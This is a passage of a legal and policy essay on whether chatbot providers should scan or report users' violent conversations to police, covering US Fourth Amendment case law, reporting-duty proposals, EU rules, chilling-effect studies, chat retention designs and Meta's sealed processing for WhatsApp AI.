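Federal law already requires a provider with "actual knowledge" of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible (18 U.S.C. § 2258A). A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so faces a fine. But the Ninth Circuit noted in *Wilson* that the law does not require providers to "search, screen, or scan" for the material.

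This distinction protects prosecutions because courts can treat a scan as a private search when providers decide for themselves whether to scan, and the duty to report begins only after a provider finds something. The Second Circuit accepted this reasoning for the messaging app Kik. Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm, explains that providers are not subject to the Fourth Amendment when they look for such material on their own initiative. If Congress ordered every provider to scan, the scans would be much like the compulsory drug tests in *Skinner*.

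Defendants have argued that present law already turns companies' monitoring into a government search. In a Wisconsin case published by FindLaw, Andreas Rauch Sharak argued that federal laws on reporting and on internet companies' liability had together made Google the government's agent. The state replied that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy under Google's terms of service or, alternatively, that the private search rule applied. But that rule applies only if Google was acting privately, so the state's second argument depends on the point he disputed.

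Voluntary scanning can still produce a large number of reports. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent the centre's CyberTipline 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content. That is about 700 reports a day, and roughly 160 for every government request for user data the company received in the same period.

This scale helps to explain the poor reports and overloaded investigators that the Stanford Internet Observatory found in the 2024 study that Cheon and colleagues cite. At ten minutes per report, OpenAI's reports alone would occupy about 20 full-time investigators for the whole six months. A report that doesn't say whether an employee viewed a file also causes delay, because after *Wilson* an officer in the western states needs to know this before deciding whether to open the file.

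Reports about threats would probably be harder to sort than reports about illegal images. An investigator can usually tell from an image that a crime has taken place, but may have to interview someone to find out whether a violent message was a serious threat.

### Proposals to extend the duty to threats

The table shows what might prompt a report under the main laws and proposals, and how far each has got.

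| Law or proposal | What would prompt a report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2258A, United States | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | In force |
| Cooper Davis Act, United States | Evidence of fentanyl, methamphetamine or counterfeit drug crimes | Expired in January 2025 |
| Duty to warn modelled on *Tarasoff* | A serious threat that software has flagged and a person has reviewed | Academic proposal |
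| Canadian federal legislation | A legal threshold, which British Columbia's premier has called for | Government has been working on it |
| Michigan Senate Bill 760 | Unclear; the bill deals with harm to others | Passed one chamber |
| Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, EU | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | In force, but its reach over private chats is unsettled |

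The Cooper Davis Act, which covered drugs rather than violence, came closest to extending the child-abuse reporting model to ordinary conversation. It would have required providers to report suspected drug crimes directly to the Drug Enforcement Administration. A Senate committee approved it in July 2023, but it expired without a vote of the full Senate. Park points out that drug crimes, unlike abuse images, depend on context. A message about "blues" could refer to counterfeit pills or to music, and threats are also hard to identify without context.

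In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), the law professor Lior models a duty for AI companies on therapists' duty to warn or protect people whom a patient threatens. Of the 50 US states, 29 impose this duty on therapists, 17 permit them to warn or protect, and four have no such rule. Lior argues that the duty could fit AI companies more easily than therapists, because therapists must break a strict promise of confidentiality to carry it out and AI companies make a weaker promise. The comparison with therapists also counts against Sam Altman's proposed AI privilege, because a therapist's confidentiality has limits when harm is pending, as the law professor Ryan Calo told The New York Times (Tech Policy Lab, *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?*, 2026).

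The original *Tarasoff* duty covers dangers that a therapist recognises or *should* recognise. The "should recognise" standard would give a provider with a billion users a strong reason to search everything. Lior's later article *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* proposes a narrower duty that would begin only when a system has flagged a user and humans have reviewed the case. Like section 2258A, this duty would depend on what the company already knows.

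The narrow duty would have covered Van Rootselaar's account, which OpenAI's staff read and debated. It might not have covered the account of Jonathan Gavalas, whose father has sued Google over his suicide. According to the lawsuit, as Lior describes it, Google's systems flagged Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Lior thinks the flags could be grounds for a duty to protect him. But if no employee reviewed them, the narrow duty would not have applied, and a provider could avoid it by reviewing fewer flags. Requiring providers to review the most serious flags within a set time would close part of that gap without specifying what they must scan.

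The company may also not know whom to warn. Tatiana Tarasoff's killer had named her to his doctors, but users who talk about violence with a chatbot often name nobody, as Lior noted in Fortune (2026). A provider could satisfy the duty by telling the police, who are better placed to identify a victim. A ruling for the Tumbler Ridge families could make something like Lior's proposal law in California without legislation.

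In Canada, the first changes came from OpenAI's promises to ministers, not from parliament. A law would bind companies that made no such promises and make it harder for OpenAI to tighten its criteria again. Canada has its own constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, so its courts would not have to follow *Skinner*.

US state legislators have introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Most attention has gone to issues other than reporting duties, such as child safety. The tracker lists Michigan's bill under "Harm to Others", a label that could equally cover a ban on chatbots encouraging violence or a duty to report violence. The number of bills is therefore poor evidence that states are about to require reports to the police.

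Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a duty that could apply. It requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it learns of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. Another article forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor users, so the EU, like the United States, separates reporting from searching.

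A hosting service stores information for its users at their request. A chatbot company could argue, as it could under the e-Evidence Regulation, that storing conversations is secondary to answering users. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services covered by its reporting under the Act. The letter also lists a developer forum and a catalogue of custom chatbots, where people publish things for others, so it does not settle whether Article 18 covers private conversations. OpenAI received no orders from member states under the Act in 2025, but that figure does not show how many suspicions the company reported.

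If Article 18 applies, OpenAI's published threshold is too narrow for Europe. A user who describes a killing planned for next year may pose no "imminent" risk, but the company could still have good reason to suspect a crime.

### Whether compulsory scanning would spoil the evidence

If Congress required every chatbot provider to scan conversations for planned violence and send matches to the police, courts would very likely treat the providers as government agents under *Skinner*. The scan would then need a warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement. No judge could issue that warrant, because it would require probable cause to search a billion people.

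If the scan was unlawful, courts could exclude much more than the flagged message. In *Wilson*, the court excluded evidence from the defendant's email account and home because it all followed from an unlawful search of four files. Excluding Heller's two messages would leave little evidence against her. Zhou's lawyers could also have challenged his former girlfriend's screenshots, because officers visited her only after OpenAI's report. However, courts are more reluctant to exclude evidence from a willing witness.

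A later warrant would not solve this problem. A warrant works in a case like *Wilson* because the provider has lawfully found something and police need permission only to open it. When the scan is unlawful, the tip that police would use to justify the warrant comes from that search.

Supporters of compulsory scanning can reply that a search is not automatically illegal when the company doing it counts as a government agent. The Supreme Court upheld the railway tests because they served public safety and not ordinary law enforcement, and Congress could say that it also wants scanning to prevent deaths. This defence would be much weaker if prosecutors routinely used the matches to charge people for what they had typed.

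Prosecutors could also argue that police relied on the law in good faith. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence that an officer had gathered under a law later held unconstitutional. The first defendants caught by compulsory scanning would therefore have trouble excluding the evidence, even if they persuaded a court that the scanning law was invalid. Prosecutions would be most at risk after such a ruling, when police could no longer claim to have relied on the law.

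Compulsory matching of known abuse images is easier to defend. Like the drug test in *Jacobsen*, a match is supposed to reveal only whether a file is illegal, so a court might decide that matching isn't a search. The same argument doesn't work for software that looks for violent plans, because it must analyse lawful conversations about films, grief and politics to decide that they are harmless.

The central argument is therefore strong against a law that compels providers to scan conversations, but weak against one that only requires them to report serious threats they have already found. Park concludes that courts would probably have treated providers as private parties even under the Cooper Davis Act. That bill also prohibited deliberate blindness to violations, which Park expected to encourage large-scale automated searches. If lawmakers let providers ignore what happens on their services,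 a careless company can escape the duty, but punishing ignorance too severely would make scanning voluntary in name only and Rauch Sharak's argument much more persuasive.

When scanning is voluntary, each company decides what to look for, but a law could still require providers to publish the facts that lead to a report, have a person review each case and record the decision. Such a law would not order anyone to search. It would not help with a provider that looks for nothing, and Lior warns that an overly broad duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring altogether. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness now that the danger is well known. They could do so in a negligence case, but they might find it harder to blame a company that can't read its users' chats because it built the service to be private.

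### What Chatrie may change

In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from Google. The case concerned data that police had demanded, and it doesn't abolish the private search rule, but it should make it harder for prosecutors to argue that users had no claim to privacy. A Wisconsin appeal court accepted a version of that argument in the Snapchat case because the defendant had broken the app's terms of service, according to Courthouse News, though the state's Supreme Court upheld the search on different grounds. In *Ackerman*, the Tenth Circuit left open whether the third-party doctrine defeated the defendant's claim to privacy in his email. The U.S. Supreme Court's comparison of location history to a user's own emails now counts against applying the doctrine to email.

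*Chatrie* could also weaken the reasoning behind the private search rule. The Ninth Circuit noted in *Wilson* that the rule and the third-party doctrine rest on the same idea, that a person who confides in someone accepts the risk of betrayal. If using an app no longer counts as sharing information with the company, it is less obvious why the user should lose protection against the police when the company looks at a chat.

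Even so, courts are unlikely to stop police from reading a threat that a company's employee has read and voluntarily handed over, because the employee could describe it to them anyway. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls *Chatrie* "primarily a modest and incremental expansion" of earlier law. If that is right, courts are more likely to limit how much police may open beyond what the employee saw.

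Gorsuch's separate opinion in *Chatrie*, which no other justice joined, matters more for compulsory scanning. He wrote that making Google look through its users' data was already a search. If a majority adopted that view, scanning required by law would be a search of every user, including the many whose conversations never reached the police.

### Limits on what happens after a report

Cheon and colleagues propose requiring a judge's approval before prosecutors punish someone for a reported conversation itself. They acknowledge that the rule on addiction-treatment records is an imperfect model for this. A chatbot provider is not a clinic, and most people do not use chatbots for treatment.

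A limit of this kind would make a reporting duty easier to defend. People would have less reason to fear that a violent thought typed in private could lead to a criminal charge, and a government defending the law in court could more credibly call it a safety measure. The limit would not make an unlawful scan lawful, because the judge would be involved only after the search.

Cheon and colleagues also propose that companies send only the relevant excerpts and the details needed to identify the user, and that police use legal process to get more. This fits well with the private search rule, since police who receive only what the reviewers read are less likely to exceed the company's search. Companies could delay or withhold notice to the user if it would obstruct an investigation, create new risks or break a legal duty of secrecy, but would have to record their reasons. The researchers also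 cite a 2025 proposal by de Mello Barreto for independent oversight of any legal duty to monitor and report.

The hardest cases for the judicial check would involve AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. If a man has an agent email a threat to his neighbour, the email is an act separate from the conversation, and prosecutors could charge him as usual. If he tells the agent to hire a killer and it refuses, everything he did is in the conversation, but he has done more than express a violent thought. Lawmakers would have to specify whether such an instruction counts as conduct, because otherwise the extra protection could cover a serious attempt to have someone killed.

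## 2026: reasons to keep conversations and reasons to discard them

Fear of being reported may stop people from telling a chatbot what is on their minds. It is hard to measure how many hold back, because there is no record of the questions they decided not to ask. Some of the best evidence on self-censorship comes from what people read and searched for online after they learned that the US government might be watching.

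### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious. He chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

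The articles averaged about 2.78 million views a month before the disclosures and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19 percent. That comparison would mislead if readers had already been losing interest, so Penney also used a regression that separates a sudden change from a trend:

views = b0 + b1 × (months since the start) + b2 × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + b3 × (months since the disclosures) + error

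In this equation, b0 is the starting level, b1 is the existing trend, b2 is the sudden change in June 2013, and b3 is any change in the trend after that. Penney first estimated b2 as a drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013. He found no significant change in the trend in that version, though his overall findings include a lasting change. He had no true control group because the disclosures could affect everyone at once, so he used other security articles and Wikipedia's most popular pages for comparison.

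Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). That is below the midpoint, so most people may have carried on as before while a minority avoided the topics.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, looked for the same effect in Google searches, using data from eleven countries on 282 search terms that independent raters had scored for sensitivity. One version of the paper reports a fall of roughly 10 percent in searches that raters thought could get someone into trouble with the government. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* says earlier research on Google traffic found a 5 percent drop that lasted only a few months. The direction of the effect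 is therefore better established than its size or duration.

Both studies concern government surveillance, not chatbots. The effect on chatbot users could be stronger, because reading about a dirty bomb is legal, while two Florida users have faced felony charges after a provider reported what they typed. It could also be weaker, because chatbots give people personal advice that an encyclopedia can't. The very frank questions in criminal cases don't show whether the effect is stronger or weaker, because they come only from people who did not hold back.

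Courts have been reluctant to treat self-censorship as an injury. Penney describes *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to the US Army's data gathering because the plaintiffs had shown no specific harm beyond feeling deterred. In 2013 the Court called similar fears about the National Security Agency too speculative. A chatbot user whose only harm was that they stopped asking questions would probably have the same difficulty challenging government access to chats.

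### What chatbot users expect

According to Cheon and colleagues, Tran and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbot users regard their conversations as sensitive. Whether users accept disclosure to a third party depends on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details.

A proactive referral can't meet the condition about identifying details, because the police need to know who the user is. A general privacy policy is also weak evidence of informed consent. Tran and colleagues' finding suggests that many users would object to referrals, at least in general. It doesn't show that they would stop confiding in chatbots, because people often keep using services whose privacy practices they dislike.

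A more direct test would compare what people ask before and after a widely reported arrest such as Carli Heller's. If questions about anger or violence fell while questions about recipes stayed level, that would be good evidence of self-censorship. Providers that keep logs could run this test now and publish the totals without revealing anyone's conversation.

They have their own reason to want the answer, since monitoring works only if people type what they are thinking. In the earlier example of a billion users, software and human reviewers together caught 72 of 100 people planning to kill. If a fifth of those planners stopped mentioning their plans, the number caught would fall to about 58, even with equally good software and reviewers. Self-censorship would also harm people who have violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them, because a chatbot can't urge them to get help if they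 never mention the thoughts.

### What a stored conversation is worth to a provider

Stored conversations let a provider notice patterns that no single message shows, such as the one in Darren Zhou's two months of messages. Old records can also help it recognise a banned user who returns, although OpenAI did not find Jesse Van Rootselaar's second account until after the attack.

Providers also need records to correct their own mistakes. When a user appeals against a ban, a reviewer can't judge whether the software wrongly flagged a short story unless the company still has the story. OpenAI also could not have cited ChatGPT's refusals in its defence without Van Rootselaar's logs.

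Keeping the same records is risky, because governments and opponents in lawsuits can demand them and thieves can steal them. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* lists earlier exposures of chatbot data through open databases, sharing features, trackers and stolen login details. It warns that AI agents with access to a user's email and files give attackers more targets.

Logs can also prove what a company knew, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs hope to use OpenAI's logs this way. Once a provider expects a lawsuit, it must preserve both the refusals that help its defence and the flags that hurt it. In practice, it has to choose a retention policy for all its users before it knows whose logs will be relevant to a lawsuit.

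Legal risk gives companies a reason to keep less chat data than would be best for public safety. The provider pays for lawyers, breaches and damages, while much of the benefit of a prevented attack goes to people who may never have used its product. But companies also have a commercial reason to keep chats, because they use them to train models and personalise answers. A provider that says it keeps chats for a long time for safety may also have commercial reasons.

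### Google's move of location history to users' phones

Google has already shown that a large company can stop holding data that police want. After it moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025, it could no longer answer geofence warrants. Police demands may not have been Google's only reason for the change.

Since the move, police with a warrant can still get the data by searching a suspect's phone, which may hold a record of months of movements. If providers kept chats only on users' devices, reverse warrants for prompts would stop working too, but police could still examine a known suspect's phone.

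Chatbots are harder to move onto a user's phone than location records, because a phone can easily store a list of places but can't run the largest models. Amazon's 2025 change to Echo recordings shifted them towards the cloud for a similar reason. A company that wants to offer a powerful model without having access to the conversations has to run it on servers that prevent its own staff from reading them.

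### How WhatsApp's sealed mode works

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (April 2025) described a way for AI to process messages without Meta being able to read them. On 13 May 2026, the company used this technology to launch Incognito Chat, a mode for private conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations".

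The promise depends on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose hardware prevents the machine's owner from looking inside while it works. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, explains the steps:

1. The app obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without identifying the user.
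2. The app connects through a relay run by another company, currently Fastly, which hides the user's network address. Meta's system then picks a machine without knowing whose conversation it will handle.
3. The machine's processor signs a statement of exactly what software it is running. The app checks this against a log kept by Cloudflare, another outside company, and doesn't connect if the software isn't listed.
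4. The app and the sealed machine agree on an encryption key that nobody else has. The question and the answer both travel encrypted.
5. The machine stores nothing. When the user asks a follow-up question, the app sends the earlier messages again.

The outside log distinguishes this design from a promise not to look. If Meta installed software that copied conversations, it would have to list that software publicly or the app would not connect. The anonymous routing makes it hard for Meta to send one person's messages to an altered machine, so spying on a single user would require compromising the whole system.

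Meta can still block some misuse, because safety software runs inside the sealed machine. Chan (2026), in *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*, quotes WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, as saying that the assistant will steer users towards helpful information, then refuse to answer, and "eventually even just stop interacting" with them. Incognito mode handles only text for now, which excludes the images that most existing law on reporting child sexual abuse material covers.

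Meta can't see what the safety software finds. The system also hides the amount of data passing between the main program and the software that classifies messages, because a change could reveal that a message was flagged. No employee can review a suspicious conversation, ban its author for what it contains, or report it to the police. Meta also can't connect one session with the next. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), closing the app or locking the phone ends a session and removes its context.

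Incognito Chat still exposes some information to Meta. When the assistant searches the web, the sealed machine sends Meta an unencrypted query, which Meta passes to a search engine. Meta allows at most five queries per question, each limited to 100 characters, and does not attach the user's identity, but a short query can still contain a person's name. ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026) reports that WhatsApp can also see that someone has used the mode. If WhatsApp keeps a record of that use, investigators could obtain the record with a warrant, but not the text of the conversation.

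It is also unclear how well outsiders can check the system. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of Cloudflare's log and found that 30 had not moved past their first entry and ten had never started, according to TechRepublic. The log may not have been working properly at launch, but this doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats. The technical paper also excludes attacks involving collusion with the hardware's manufacturers, and acknowledges that the memory on the Nvidia chips is not encrypted. Meta's claim that it cannot read conversations therefore means only that reading them would be very difficult and probably detectable.

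Even if the seal works perfectly, it makes Meta harder to hold responsible for its assistant's answers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, thinks people's questions should stay private but worries about a lack of accountability. If a family believed the assistant had encouraged a suicide, Meta would have no log to give them. Meta would also lose evidence for its own defence, but the family would normally have to prove its case first, so missing logs would probably hurt the family more.

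In this mode, Meta's own product writes half of the conversation, whereas debates about encrypted messaging usually concern companies that carry messages between other people. That strengthens the argument that Meta should be responsible for what the product writes, and it is one reason to want a record that users or their families could choose to disclose. WhatsApp already lets users create such records on their phones for some features that use the technology, though the setting is off by default.

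### Four designs compared

The table compares WhatsApp's approach with three others. In the live-screening design, software reads each message as it arrives, and the provider then keeps nothing.

| Task | Full logs | Short retention, flagged chats kept | Live screening, nothing stored | Sealed processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking misuse in the moment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside the sealed machine |
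| Finding slow-building plans | Yes, over months or years | Within the retention period, or from earlier flags | Only within one conversation | Only within one conversation |
| Referral to the police | Yes, with full context | Yes, with recent context | Only if staff act during the conversation | No |
| Answering a warrant | Whole history | Recent and flagged chats | Account details only | Account details, and perhaps a record of use |
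| Clearing an innocent user | Yes | If the chat is recent or flagged | Only from the user's own copy | Only from the user's own copy |
| Checking errors | Wrong flags and missed plans | Mainly wrong flags | Only on test conversations | Only on test conversations |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer services fall between full logs and short retention, because the companies keep most chats until the user deletes them.

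All four designs can block a harmful answer. A provider that mainly fears giving someone instructions for a weapon therefore loses less by discarding conversations, although it will learn less about which harmful answers got through. The loss is much greater when the danger lies in what the user intends to do, because blocking an answer doesn't warn the person at risk, as when refusing to help Zhou plan an attack would not have warned his former girlfriend.

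Short retention also limits what a provider can learn about the plans it missed. In the example of a billion users, the provider could examine the flagged chats and find that 72 of its 172 reports were correct, but it would have deleted the chats of the 28 planners it missed. Keeping a random sample would hardly help, because the provider would have to keep the chats of about 36 million people to expect to find even one of the 28. It would usually learn of a missed planner only after an attack, and by then the chats might be gone.

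The length of the retention period matters too. If OpenAI had kept only the last 30 days of Zhou's messages, reviewers would have seen about half of what the police received, unless an earlier flag had saved more. A provider that keeps flagged chats should also keep the messages around them. Otherwise, in the antifreeze example, it may save the wife's question but lose the mention of the dog.

Someone accused on the basis of a forged screenshot of a conversation has an interest in long retention. If the provider stores nothing, the lack of a matching record can't help clear them.

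The designs also differ in how well they protect users against court orders. The May 2025 order against OpenAI showed that a short retention period protects users only until a court stops the deletions. A court could perhaps order a provider that screens messages live to start recording them. Meta would find it harder to obey such an order for one user, because it would have to change software that every user relies on and list the change publicly.

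For a general-purpose chatbot, short retention with flagged chats kept looks like the best default of the four. It gives reviewers enough context to assess most threats, while the great majority of conversations are soon deleted. The main drawback is that the provider will miss some plans that develop over many months. A provider can also offer a sealed mode, as Meta does, for questions about health or money that people would otherwise not ask. Some people planning violence will probably use it too, and Meta cannot find out how many.

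### Records left by models on a user's own computer

Running a model on one's own computer also prevents a provider from monitoring its use, but the computer can keep a detailed record. For *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Shariq Murtuza installed Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on clean Windows and Linux systems and examined what they left on the disk and in memory. He recovered the prompts, as well as logs showing which models had run.

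LM Studio and Ollama are easier to investigate than llama.cpp because they use predictable folders, while llama.cpp leaves its files wherever the user installed it. Murtuza assumed that investigators had legal authority to copy the whole machine and that its owner was not an expert in hiding evidence, so his results may not hold for every suspect.

In one of Murtuza's scenarios, an employee uses a local model to process an employer's confidential documents because it sends nothing over the network. The employer's network monitoring would miss this, but an examination of the computer could recover the prompts. It could also expose the employee's medical or financial questions, and Murtuza argues that investigators who find such material must stay within the limits of their warrant. A provider answering a warrant can hand over only the conversations from the dates a judge has approved, but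 investigators who seize a computer have the whole history, and the employee has to rely on them not to read what the warrant doesn't cover.
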